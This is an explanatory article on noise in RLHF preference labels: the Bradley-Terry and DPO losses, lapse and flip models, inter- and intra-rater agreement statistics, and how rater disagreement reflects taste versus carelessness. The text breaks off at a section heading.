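# Rater noise, fatigue and inattention in preference data, and how they depart from the Bradley-Terry noise model

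## What the standard model assumes about rater error, and what a lapse is

A rater compares two responses and picks the one they judge to be better. Each recorded choice is a preference label, and a collection of these labels is called preference data. Developers use preference data to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write down rules for one. The standard statistical model of raters' choices, Bradley-Terry, assumes that raters make many mistakes on pairs of nearly equal quality and almost none on pairs where one response is plainly better. Raters who are tired, or who are clicking through to the end of a batch, make mistakes that don't follow this pattern.

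### From a comparison to a trained model

The rater reads a prompt and two responses to it, usually side by side. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, participants answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and could add a note explaining their choice. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work. That scale has no midpoint, so raters could not choose a tie. Anthropic, like others, then reduced the grades to a binary signal for training, so "much better" and "slightly better" became the same label. The training program receives a list of triples, each containing a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻.

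The people who collect these labels know that some are bad. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left out 151 of its 972 main judgements because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour by the rater. Outsiders can hardly tell how typical that is. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

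Developers use the surviving labels to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It is usually a copy of the language model with one extra layer. Developers adjust it until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Human judgement enters only through the labels, so the training procedure's assumptions about rater error also affect the reward model.

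### The Bradley-Terry model

Write r(x, y) for the value of response y to prompt x, and call the difference in value between two responses A and B the reward gap, Δ = r(x, A) − r(x, B). The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the rater chooses A as

P(A chosen) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)).

The probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their values. Adding the same amount to the value of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the labels carry no information about absolute quality. The gap is measured in log-odds, so at a gap of Δ, the odds that the rater picks the better response are exp(Δ) to 1. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

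The chance that the rater picks the worse response is 1 − σ(Δ), and it falls quickly.

| Reward gap Δ | Odds in favour of the better response | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 26.9% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 11.9% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.7% |

Bradley-Terry is the two-option form of a wider noisy-rational model, in which people choose better options more often and err less as the gap between the options grows. In Bradley-Terry, this pattern of errors is called logistic noise. At a gap of zero, neither response is better, and "error" means only that the choice could go either way.

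*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, places Bradley-Terry among the random utility models. In these models, the rater perceives the value of each response with a random disturbance added, and picks whichever response then looks better. If the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula above. The model therefore attributes rater error to imperfect perception, and assumes that the rater always reads both responses and tries to pick the better one.

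To fit a reward model, developers choose the parameters under which the observed labels are most probable. That means minimising the negative log-likelihood, averaged over the data:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

If the reward model already scores the chosen response 2 units above the other, the loss on the label is 0.13. If it scores the two equally, the loss is 0.69. If it scores the chosen response 5 units below the other, the loss is 5.0, and beyond that the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap. Such a large loss is reasonable if Bradley-Terry is right, because a label against a gap of 5 should turn up only about once in 150 comparisons, so seeing one is good evidence that the gap is smaller than 5. It is much less reasonable if the rater chose that response because of a momentary distraction.

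*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the Bradley-Terry objective as the basis of the most common way to train a reward model. It also warns that preference labels are not ground truth, partly because people judge under time pressure.

### The same assumption inside DPO

Many developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the language model on the labels directly, a method that goes by the initials DPO. The derivation is short. Call the language model π and its frozen starting point π₀. Suppose the aim is to earn high reward while staying close to π₀, with a constant β that sets how much staying close counts. The best possible π for that aim multiplies the probability of each response under π₀ by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward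 gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute Z(x) cheaply, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference. Putting that difference into the loss above gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ).

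In direct preference optimization (DPO), the language model serves as its own reward model. A response has a high reward when the trained model is more likely to produce it than the starting model was. DPO makes the same assumption about rater error as a separate reward model does, so switching to it simplifies training but leaves the developer equally exposed to bad labels.

### Lapses

A lapse is a label that a rater gives without regard to the reward gap: a careless click, a guess after reading neither response, a slip of the hand. Let λ be the lapse rate, the share of labels that are lapses, and treat each lapse as the toss of a fair coin. The rest of the time the rater follows Bradley-Terry. The probability of choosing A becomes

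P(A chosen) = (1 − λ) σ(Δ) + λ/2.

With λ at 10%, the predicted error rate at a gap of 1 rises from 26.9% to 29.2%, which few people would notice in a dataset. At a gap of 5 it rises from 0.7% to 5.6%, about eight times as many errors. At a gap of zero it stays at 50%, because Bradley-Terry already predicts a coin toss there. The error rate never falls below λ/2, however large the gap. Lapses are therefore easiest to detect on clear pairs, those with a reward gap known to be large.

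Another common way of writing down bad labels starts from flips. The rater makes a Bradley-Terry choice, and then something reverses the label with probability ε, the flip rate:

P(A chosen) = (1 − ε) σ(Δ) + ε (1 − σ(Δ)) = (1 − 2ε) σ(Δ) + ε.

Setting ε = λ/2 turns this into the lapse formula, because a coin toss reverses the label the rater would have given only half the time. A 10% rate of coin-toss lapses and a 5% rate of flips therefore produce the same distribution of labels, and the labels alone can't distinguish them. A claim of "10% noise" is ambiguous by a factor of two unless it specifies which rate it means.

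Both versions are used for language-model data. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which studies labels from ordinary users of a chat service, writes the choice probability as 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), where p is the Bradley-Terry probability and η is the user's attentiveness. This is the lapse formula with λ = 1 − η. A user follows Bradley-Terry when η = 1 and chooses each response with probability 1/2 when η = 0. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) model errors as flips instead. They treat the Bradley-Terry choice as the one the rater really intended, which is then sometimes reversed, for instance because a distraction broke the rater's concentration.

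The two works modify the simple formula in different ways. *Users as Annotators* gives each user a separate η, so the lapse rate varies between people. Xu and colleagues let ε vary between pairs because errors surely depend on what the rater is reading (long responses, for example, are more tiring to compare). Pooled labels don't reveal differences in lapse rate between raters. If raters get their pairs at random, a pool where everyone lapses one time in ten yields the same overall choice probabilities as a pool where nine raters never lapse and the tenth always does. Keeping the rater's identity with each label makes it possible to distinguish these cases, and in the second the obvious remedy is to drop the tenth rater.

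### The 10% assumption of 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) considered lapses some years before anyone trained a chatbot from human comparisons. It used such comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Contractors watched two clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred. They could also call the clips equally good, which the training counted as half a vote for each, or say that they could not compare them, which removed the pair from the data. An average answer took three to five seconds, and a contractor compared several hundred to several thousand pairs for a task.

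Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss but changed the choice probability to include "a 10% chance that the human responds uniformly at random", which is the lapse formula with λ = 0.1. They reasoned that human raters have a constant probability of error that "doesn't decay to 0 as the difference in reward difference becomes extreme".

Their model holds the chance of a random response constant. The chance of an error still varies with the gap and approaches 5% on extreme pairs, because half the random responses are right by luck. In training, a single contrary label can therefore add at most −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss, whereas under plain Bradley-Terry the loss has no upper limit.

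The 10% figure is a working assumption. Christiano and colleagues list it among several changes that had helped in early experiments, and they point to later ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. Those ablations remove the ensemble of reward models, the regularisation, the collection of fresh labels during training and a few other things, but never the 10%. Even if 10% was right for contractors watching two-second clips, there is no particular reason for it to be right for someone comparing two long answers about tax law, who would be far more tempted not to read properly.

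Their reason seems sound nonetheless, and it is a little odd that the correction did not become standard. Neither the reward-model loss nor the DPO loss in Rafailov and colleagues' paper includes a lapse term.

### Older versions of the idea

Psychologists who study perception have dealt with the same problem for decades. In *The psychometric function I*, Wichmann and Hill fit curves of accuracy against stimulus strength. In one example, an observer in a visual detection task blinks on the last of 300 trials, has to guess, and guesses wrong. That one error lowers the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if the fit allows no lapses, but the slope stays close to its original value, at 1.062, if the fit allows a few. Their lapse rate is the share of wrong answers at the top of the curve, so it corresponds to ε here and to half of λ. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* also treats a lapse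 as a coin toss, with accuracy of 0.5. Wichmann and Hill cap the lapse rate at 0.06 and suggest that an observer who really exceeds it needs encouragement "or possibly replacement". The 10% of Christiano and colleagues is 0.05 on that scale, just under the cap.

Economists often call such a mistake a tremble. *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories* (Camerer and Harless, 1994) compared theories of choice between gambles. According to *Which Error Story is Best?* (Carbone and Hey, 1999), it assumed a fixed probability that a person reports the opposite of their true preference, whatever the question. This kind of tremble is a flip of an otherwise error-free choice, with no logistic noise. Carbone and Hey compared this account with one in which people misjudge the difference in value by a random amount, much as in Bradley-Terry. They fitted both to the choices of 80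 people, who had each answered the same 100 questions on two occasions. Each account fitted many people better than the other did, and Carbone and Hey concluded that looking for one account to suit everybody would be seriously misleading. The lapse formula allows for both kinds of error, which is some reason to use it even when nobody knows the right λ.

### What counts as a departure from Bradley-Terry

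The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for guessing on a truly close pair. Lambert shows two completions that ChatGPT once offered him for comparison, so similar in content that the choice between them would almost inevitably be noisy. If ten raters split five to five on such a pair, their labels match the model's prediction, because the gap is near zero. Training on those labels correctly leads the reward model to score the two completions about equally. Disagreement between raters therefore doesn't prove carelessness. A single error on a clear pair doesn't prove it either, since logistic noise alone produces about seven errors per thousand comparisons at a gap of 5. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* uses "lapse" only for errors that would remain however easy the item became.

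Constant lapses do depart from the model, for the reason already given: they put a floor under the error rate.

Guessing on a *hidden difference* also departs from the Bradley-Terry model, and does more harm. The reward gap is large, but the rater can see it only with effort, for example by checking a calculation in a fluent but subtly wrong response. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes pairs that are hard because the responses are close from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden, and notes that Bradley-Terry treats both as small gaps. A lapse rate of 10% makes about one label in twenty wrong on a clear pair, but on a hidden difference nearly half the labels can be wrong. Hiring more raters of the same kind only estimates the even split more precisely.

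Fatigue makes the error rate depend on when the rater gave the label. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that when three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. The paper interprets this as a sign of labelling on autopilot. The trend was clear in two of the three people. The sample is tiny and the task differs from comparing responses, but if the same thing happens with preference labels, a single λ for the whole dataset will be too high for the early labels and too low for the late ones.

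Finally, raters may lean towards one side of the screen. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an open dataset of human comparisons, has a 5.1% difference in favour of the second response. Raters may remember better what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. A mild lean distorts the results on close pairs, which lapses leave unchanged. Suppose the lean adds half a unit to the apparent value of the response on the right. An even pair then splits 62 to 38, while on a pair with a gap of 5 the error rate reaches only 1.1% even when the better response is on the left. If a rater stops reading and always clicks on the right, but the software places the responses at random, the better one is on the right half the time, so those clicks affect the reward model in the same way as ordinary coin-toss lapses.

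## Measuring how far raters agree with each other

A dataset with only one label per pair gives no direct sign of how noisy the labels are. Researchers usually start by having several people label the same pairs and counting how often their labels match. Many papers that present a preference dataset report this figure, called inter-rater agreement. It is a poor measure of how careful the raters were, because attentive raters also disagree, both on close pairs and on matters of taste. It also depends heavily on how the researchers count ties and which labels they discard before calculating it.

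### Collecting labels that overlap

Researchers have to plan for several people to judge the same prompts, since some of the best-known datasets don't have this overlap. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists one rater per prompt for both PRISM and Anthropic's HH ("helpful" and "harmless") data, so nobody can calculate agreement from those labels. The paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, includes 2,582 prompts for which at least ten people each chose among the same four responses.

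The sample should come at random from the pairs that will go into training. Researchers who select hard pairs will get lower agreement from equally careful raters. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a dataset of paired research reports. The researchers removed the weak reports before any rater saw them, because a model learns little from a pair with an obvious winner. This filtering may be a good way to build a training set, but it makes the agreement figure hard to compare with figures from other datasets.

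Each rater should also see the two responses in their own random order. Two raters who always choose the response on the right without reading will agree on every pair if they see the same order, but on only about half if the order is randomized separately for each rater.

The sample needs to be fairly large. With 300 pairs and agreement near 78%, the 95% margin of error is almost five percentage points either way.

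### Ties and splits

When raters may call a tie, the agreement figure depends on how researchers count ties. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had students on a graduate computer science course relabel 720 pairs from the HH data, two students to a pair. The students could choose A, B or "None", and chose "None" a fifth of the time. The two students gave the same label on 59% of pairs. Agreement rises to 81% if "None" from either student counts as agreeing with any label from the other.

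A third option is to drop every pair on which either student chose "None". The published percentages imply that exactly one student did so on 22% of pairs and both did on about 9%. That leaves 69% of pairs, and the students agreed on roughly 50 of every 69, or 72%. The same labels therefore give an agreement rate of 59%, 72% or 81%, depending on how researchers treat ties. Dropping ties seems sensible if the developer will also drop them from training, but researchers can use any of the three methods if they report which one.

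With three or more raters, some papers report how often all of them agreed. That share falls as the number of raters grows, even if the raters are equally good, so it isn't comparable with a two-rater figure. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. In *SocialArena* (2026), three people chose among four possible labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of samples, and exactly two agreed on another 52.54%. When exactly two agree, one of the three possible pairs of raters matches, so the chance that a randomly chosen pair agreed was 39.2% plus a third of 52.5%, or about 57%. Two raters guessing at random among four labels would agree 25% of the time.

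### Correcting for chance

Two raters who toss coins agree on half of all pairs, so 70% is less impressive than it sounds. Chance-corrected figures rescale agreement so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. For two raters the usual one is Cohen's kappa, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two raters labeled independently, each using each label as often as they actually did. Suppose two raters label 100 pairs. They both choose A on 45 and both choose B on 35, so p_o = 0.80. One rater chose A 60 times and the other 50 times, so p_e = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

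Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree, if nearly all labels are the same. *PairPref* (2026) reports a check in which one rater accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of items, but p_e is also 99.5%, so kappa is zero. This is rarely a problem in preference data, because random ordering makes A and B about equally common. When they are equally common and there are no ties, p_e is one half and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. An agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of 0.6, and 90% gives 0.8.

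In many interfaces, raters grade how much better the chosen response is. Researchers then measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives a disagreement more weight the further apart the two grades are. With the common quadratic weights, the weight is the square of the distance. On a scale from −3 ("A much better") to +3 ("B much better"), a disagreement between opposite ends has a weight of 36, while one between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" has a weight of only 4. For training a reward model, the second case is a complete disagreement, because the two raters preferred different responses. A weighted kappa can therefore be high on data where raters often disagree about which response is better.

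Cohen's kappa handles two raters at a time. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number, so long as every pair has the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing labels. It compares the disagreement inside pairs, D_o, with the disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset, D_e:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

In an example with four pairs, three raters give the labels AAA, AAB, BB and BB, with one rater skipping the last two pairs. There are five As and five Bs. Two labels drawn at random from the ten differ with probability 5/9, so D_e = 0.556. Only the AAB pair contains disagreement. Two of its three combinations of two raters differ, and it holds three of the ten labels, so D_o = 2/3 × 3/10 = 0.2. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2/0.556 = 0.64.

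The choice between Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha hardly matters when every rater has labelled every item. In *SPOT* (2025), which studies comments in French online conversations, three raters labelled the same 500 items, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.8036 and an alpha of 0.8037. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa when every rater has labelled every item, and alpha otherwise. Large projects usually spread pairs over hundreds of people, so alpha is the natural default for them.

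Handbooks set thresholds for these numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, for example, calls values above 0.6 generally acceptable and values above 0.8 strong. Such thresholds make little sense for preference data, because even perfectly attentive raters can fall far below them. If every pair had a reward gap of 1, attentive Bradley-Terry raters would agree 61% of the time, for a kappa of 0.21.

### What researchers have measured

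The largest recent set of unfiltered two-way choices comes from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*. Sixteen experts, each with at least a master's degree, compared 5,651 pairs of research reports, and three experts judged each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, exactly the value the conversion above gives when both labels are used equally often and there are no ties. Agreement varied by subject, from a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation to 0.348 for the arts.

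In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) found somewhat higher agreement. Three PhD students labelled 300 pairs of Chinese responses as a win for A, a win for B or a tie, and any two of them gave the same label to between 76.67% and 80% of the pairs. The sample is small. The raters may also have had more in common than a typical pool, since all three were native Chinese speakers with research interests in computer science.

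*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest agreement in the recent literature, a weighted kappa of 0.890 over 40,476 pairs, but this figure needs the most care to interpret. Three to five people graded each pair on a six-point scale with no option for a tie. The researchers then kept the three grades closest to each other, and discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. They attribute the high figure partly to this filtering, along with strict recruitment and the removal of poor raters.

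A kappa calculated after such filtering reflects the filter as much as the raters. If five raters chose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three would always choose the same option, so keeping the three closest labels would give a kappa of 1. The effect is less extreme with real raters on a six-point scale, but filtering still raises kappa. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), which collected helpfulness ratings of single responses, weighted kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers kept the three closest ratings and the vendor reviewed the work. Dsouza and Kovatchev raised the kappa for their students' choices from 0.40 to 0.64 by removing the 13% of pairs with the widest disagreement.

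*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual labels behind two 2024 datasets, including labels that filtering had removed. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses. HelpSteer2 raters scored each response separately, so the paper takes the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Kappa for the HelpSteer2 project can therefore be 0.389 or close to 0.9, depending partly on whether the calculation includes the outlying labels.

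Older agreement figures are mostly of historical interest, since the rated responses came from much weaker models. Jin and colleagues put agreement in earlier work at 60% to 75%, citing papers including those on Anthropic's HH data and on InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared raters with domain experts instead of with each other and found about 70% consistency.

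*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative of the older sources because it breaks agreement down by task. Four raters labeled each of 1,752 pairs, and the paper measures how often one rater matched the most common label among the other three. Agreement averaged 67.0%. It was highest for reasoning over numerical data (74.3%) and extracting facts from a text (73.8%), and lowest for brainstorming (62.6%) and open questions (59.5%). Raters match a majority of three at least as often as they match a single other rater, so two-rater agreement in these data was probably between 62% and 67%.

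| Source | Pairs | Raters per pair | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, 2026 | 5,651, deliberately hard | 3 | Raters pick one report | 71.4%; Fleiss' κ 0.428 |
| *SocialArena*, 2026 | not comparable: four possible labels | 3 | One of four labels must match | about 57%, from the reported splits |
| Jin and colleagues, 2025 | 300 | 3 | A third label | 76.7% to 80.0% |
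| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 40,476 | 3 kept out of 3 to 5 | Not offered | Weighted κ 0.890, after filtering |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | 720 | 2 | "None" allowed | 59% strict, 81% lenient; weighted κ 0.40 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref (2024 data) | about 10,000 | 4 | Allowed | Weighted κ 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 (2024 data) | about 12,000 | 3 to 5 | Equal scores | Weighted κ 0.389 |
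| Lyu and colleagues, 2024 | 1,752 | 4 | Allowed, 4.9% of labels | 67.0%, one rater against the other three |

### Why agreement does not reveal the lapse rate

Suppose two raters have the same probability p of choosing A on some pair, and choose independently. They both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Under the lapse formula, p = (1 − λ)σ(Δ) + λ/2. Putting this in and averaging over the dataset gives

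agreement = 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − λ)² × average of (2σ(Δ) − 1)².

The lapse rate and the reward gaps affect measured agreement only as a product, so careless raters judging clear pairs can agree as often as careful raters judging close pairs.

An agreement rate of 73%, typical of the figures above, corresponds to a p of about 0.84 and can arise in several ways. Raters will agree this often if they never lapse and every pair has a reward gap of 1.65, or if every pair is obvious and 32% of labels are lapses. A lapse rate of 10% with reward gaps of 1.96 gives the same agreement, as does a dataset without lapses in which 46% of pairs are obvious and the rest are toss-ups. The toss-ups might be close pairs, or pairs with hidden differences that no rater took the trouble to find. Chance correction doesn't distinguish these cases, since kappa is 0.46 in all of them.

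| Agreement | Gap of every pair, if nobody lapses | Lapse rate, if every pair is obvious |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.96 | 55% |
| 67% | 1.33 | 42% |
| 73% | 1.65 | 32% |
| 80% | 2.06 | 23% |
| 90% | 2.89 | 11% |

The right-hand column is still of some use as an upper limit. If lapses are independent coin tosses, raters who agree 80% of the time lapse on at most 23% of labels, and on fewer if close pairs cause some of the disagreement. The limit fails if careless raters share a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer response, because they then agree with each other. By the same formula, raters with the 10% lapse rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed would agree on 90.5% of obvious pairs. The unfiltered two-way figures are all well below that, so if 10% is roughly right, most of the disagreement in preference data has some other source.

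Differences between subject areas also suggest that inattention isn't the only cause of disagreement. A constant lapse rate multiplies kappa by the same factor in every area, so it can't explain why experts agree more about law than about the arts. Lyu and colleagues' raters had also passed a test that required at least nine correct labels on ten easy pairs, and they spent about three minutes on each label. People may be more careful on an entrance test than after hours of work, but careless clicks alone are unlikely to explain 33% disagreement in such a group.

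Researchers often use disagreement between raters to measure how difficult an item is. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* supports this reading by showing that a language model judge matched the human verdict more often when the five raters agreed. But lapses in attention would produce that pattern too. When five raters split three to two because of careless clicks, the majority is more likely to be wrong, and even a perfect judge will match it less often.

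It is also a mistake to treat agreement between raters as a ceiling on a reward model's accuracy. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* describes its 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels, and compares it with the 65.68% that its best model reached. But the test labels are majority votes among three experts, and a majority is more predictable than a single vote. If raters had the same probability p of picking the better report in every pair, about 0.83, a model that always picked the better report would match the majority 92% of the time. The ceiling drops to 71.4% only if the data consist entirely of obvious pairs and pure toss-ups. The true ceiling lies between these two figures, so label noise may explain less of the model's remaining error than the paper suggests.

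### Differences of taste

So far both raters have had the same p. But people also want different things, so raters may agree only 73% of the time even if nobody makes mistakes. Suppose that on every pair 84% of people firmly prefer one response and 16% firmly prefer the other. Two people picked at random will agree 73% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled labels will give a gap of 1.65, as though everyone were slightly unsure.

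Zhang and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement in real data is of this kind. They counted pairs on which raters preferred different responses, excluding those on which every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater on each side considered their choice significantly better.

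They then read 100 of these splits from each dataset and listed ten causes. A split can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
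| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In a typical split over length, raters compared a 356-word response with a 53-word response to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Two attentive people could easily choose differently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from rater error, which contradicts the usual practice of treating the minority label as noise.

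The percentages are good evidence that raters often have something reasonable to disagree about, but weaker evidence of why any particular rater chose as they did. The list has no entry for careless clicks, and its last row covers mistakes in the responses, which a rater may overlook. If a rater clicks at random on the necklace pair, the split will be recorded as a disagreement about length. Distinguishing random clicks from real disagreements about length would require the same analysis of pairs on which raters agreed, since those responses differ in length too.

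Lapses could also produce many splits. With four raters, a 10% lapse rate and only obvious pairs, about 19% of pairs would have at least one dissenting label. That is nearly half the share in MultiPref, although the comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues left out the mildest disagreements.

Taste does matter when responses express different values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed 15,000 people in five countries responses written to be, for example, more traditional or more secular, and found that preferences differed widely within every country. Raters seldom get the chance to disagree in this way in ordinary preference data. For 60% to 80% of prompts, a set of four responses from one model contained none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards "survival" values (economic and physical security). That may be why length and format are so prominent in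 the table of causes.

Kraus and Kroll propose deciding in advance which disagreements count as noise. If the task has one right answer, such as how many times a name occurs in a document, a dissenting label is an error. If raters have to draw on their own beliefs, researchers should expect different answers and keep them all. Kraus and Kroll warn against forcing agreement through ever more detailed instructions. They describe a study of television violence in which the coders agreed with each other, but the strict definitions they followed put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have accepted.

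Comparing two chatbot responses usually involves both checking facts and judging style by taste, so classifying whole tasks as one or the other has limited use. Repeat labels from the same person are more direct evidence of whether a choice reflects taste or noise, because someone with a settled taste will make the same choice again, while someone who chose at random the first time will match that choice only half the time.

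## Measuring how far raters agree with themselves

Intra-rater agreement is the share of repeated pairs on which a rater gives the same label both times. A rater's tastes usually stay the same between the two viewings, so a changed label usually has another cause. The rater may have liked both options about equally, found the difference hard to see, lapsed in attention, or changed their mind.

Few researchers measure raters' agreement with themselves in preference data. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, point out that studies of essay grading, physical therapy and clinical diagnosis routinely report self-agreement, while studies of language data often leave it out. Language models used as judges are inconsistent too. *Rating Roulette* ran three models three times each on MT-bench, a set of two-turn conversations with pairs of chatbots, and the most consistent model gave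 the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

### What a repeat removes

Suppose rater i chooses response A with probability pᵢ every time they see a certain pair, and the two occasions are independent. The rater gives the same label twice with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)², the agreement formula for two identical raters. Two different people drawn from a large pool agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², where m is the average of pᵢ. Averaging self-agreement over the pool and subtracting agreement between raters leaves

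self-agreement − agreement between raters = 2 × variance of pᵢ.

On the same pairs, then, raters must, on average, agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with each other, and the difference measures how much their preferences vary from person to person. In the earlier example, where firm tastes split people 84 to 16, two people agree 73% of the time, but each person agrees with themselves every time. The difference of 27 points is 2 × 0.84 × 0.16. If everyone instead has the same mild preference and chooses A with probability 0.84, people agree with themselves and with each other 73% of the time. Two different people therefore agree equally often in both cases, and telling the cases apart requires repeated labels from the same person.

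The variance includes any stable difference between people, so it also rises if one rater lapses more often than another. Removing taste still leaves a mixture of lapses and logistic noise. As with two raters, the agreement figure alone can't separate them and gives only an upper limit on the lapse rate.

Repeated comparisons also fail to detect any mistake that a rater makes consistently. Someone who always picks the longer response without reading will have perfect self-agreement. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise the related case of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Such a rater will pass every retest, even if the developer meant something else by the word.

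### Running a retest

Researchers draw a random sample of pairs that a rater has already judged and show them again, with the same scale and instructions. The rater shouldn't see their earlier answers, because they might copy them and because people seem to adjust their preferences to match what they believe they chose. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites experiments in which psychologists secretly switched the face a person had picked, and the false choice carried over into that person's later choices.

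The two responses should swap sides on at least some of the repeats. A rater who always clicks on the right will repeat every choice if the order stays the same and contradict every choice if it is reversed. Reversing half the repeats shows how much of the apparent consistency comes from a habit of clicking on one side. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the two kinds of repeat as separate tests, in which inconsistency over time suggests that the rater has no real preference and inconsistency after a reversal suggests that the rater is putting in too little effort.

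The right delay between the two ratings is harder to choose, because remembering earlier answers raises measured self-agreement and real changes of mind lower it. If a rater remembers and copies their earlier answer on 20% of repeats, and would otherwise give the same label 60% of the time, measured self-agreement is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. If a rater would normally repeat 80% of their labels but has come to prefer the other response on 10% of pairs, self-agreement falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The two biases can cancel out, and a retest with a single delay can't detect either of them.

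Researchers can repeat some pairs after an hour and others after a week. Logistic noise lowers agreement equally at both delays, as do lapses if the rater is equally alert each time, so lower agreement after a week than after an hour suggests fading memory or changing preferences. Much longer delays are risky on contested subjects. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people answered the same political questions months apart, and their answers on several issues were close to random. They take this as a sign that many respondents had no opinion to begin with, though some may have changed their minds.

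Having raters repeat about 320 comparisons gives an estimate of self-agreement with a 95% margin of error of five percentage points, if the true rate is around 70%. In a project with 10,000 labels, this adds roughly 3% to the cost. The repeats should come from many raters, because answers from the same person are not independent.

### A retest of preferences between chatbot responses

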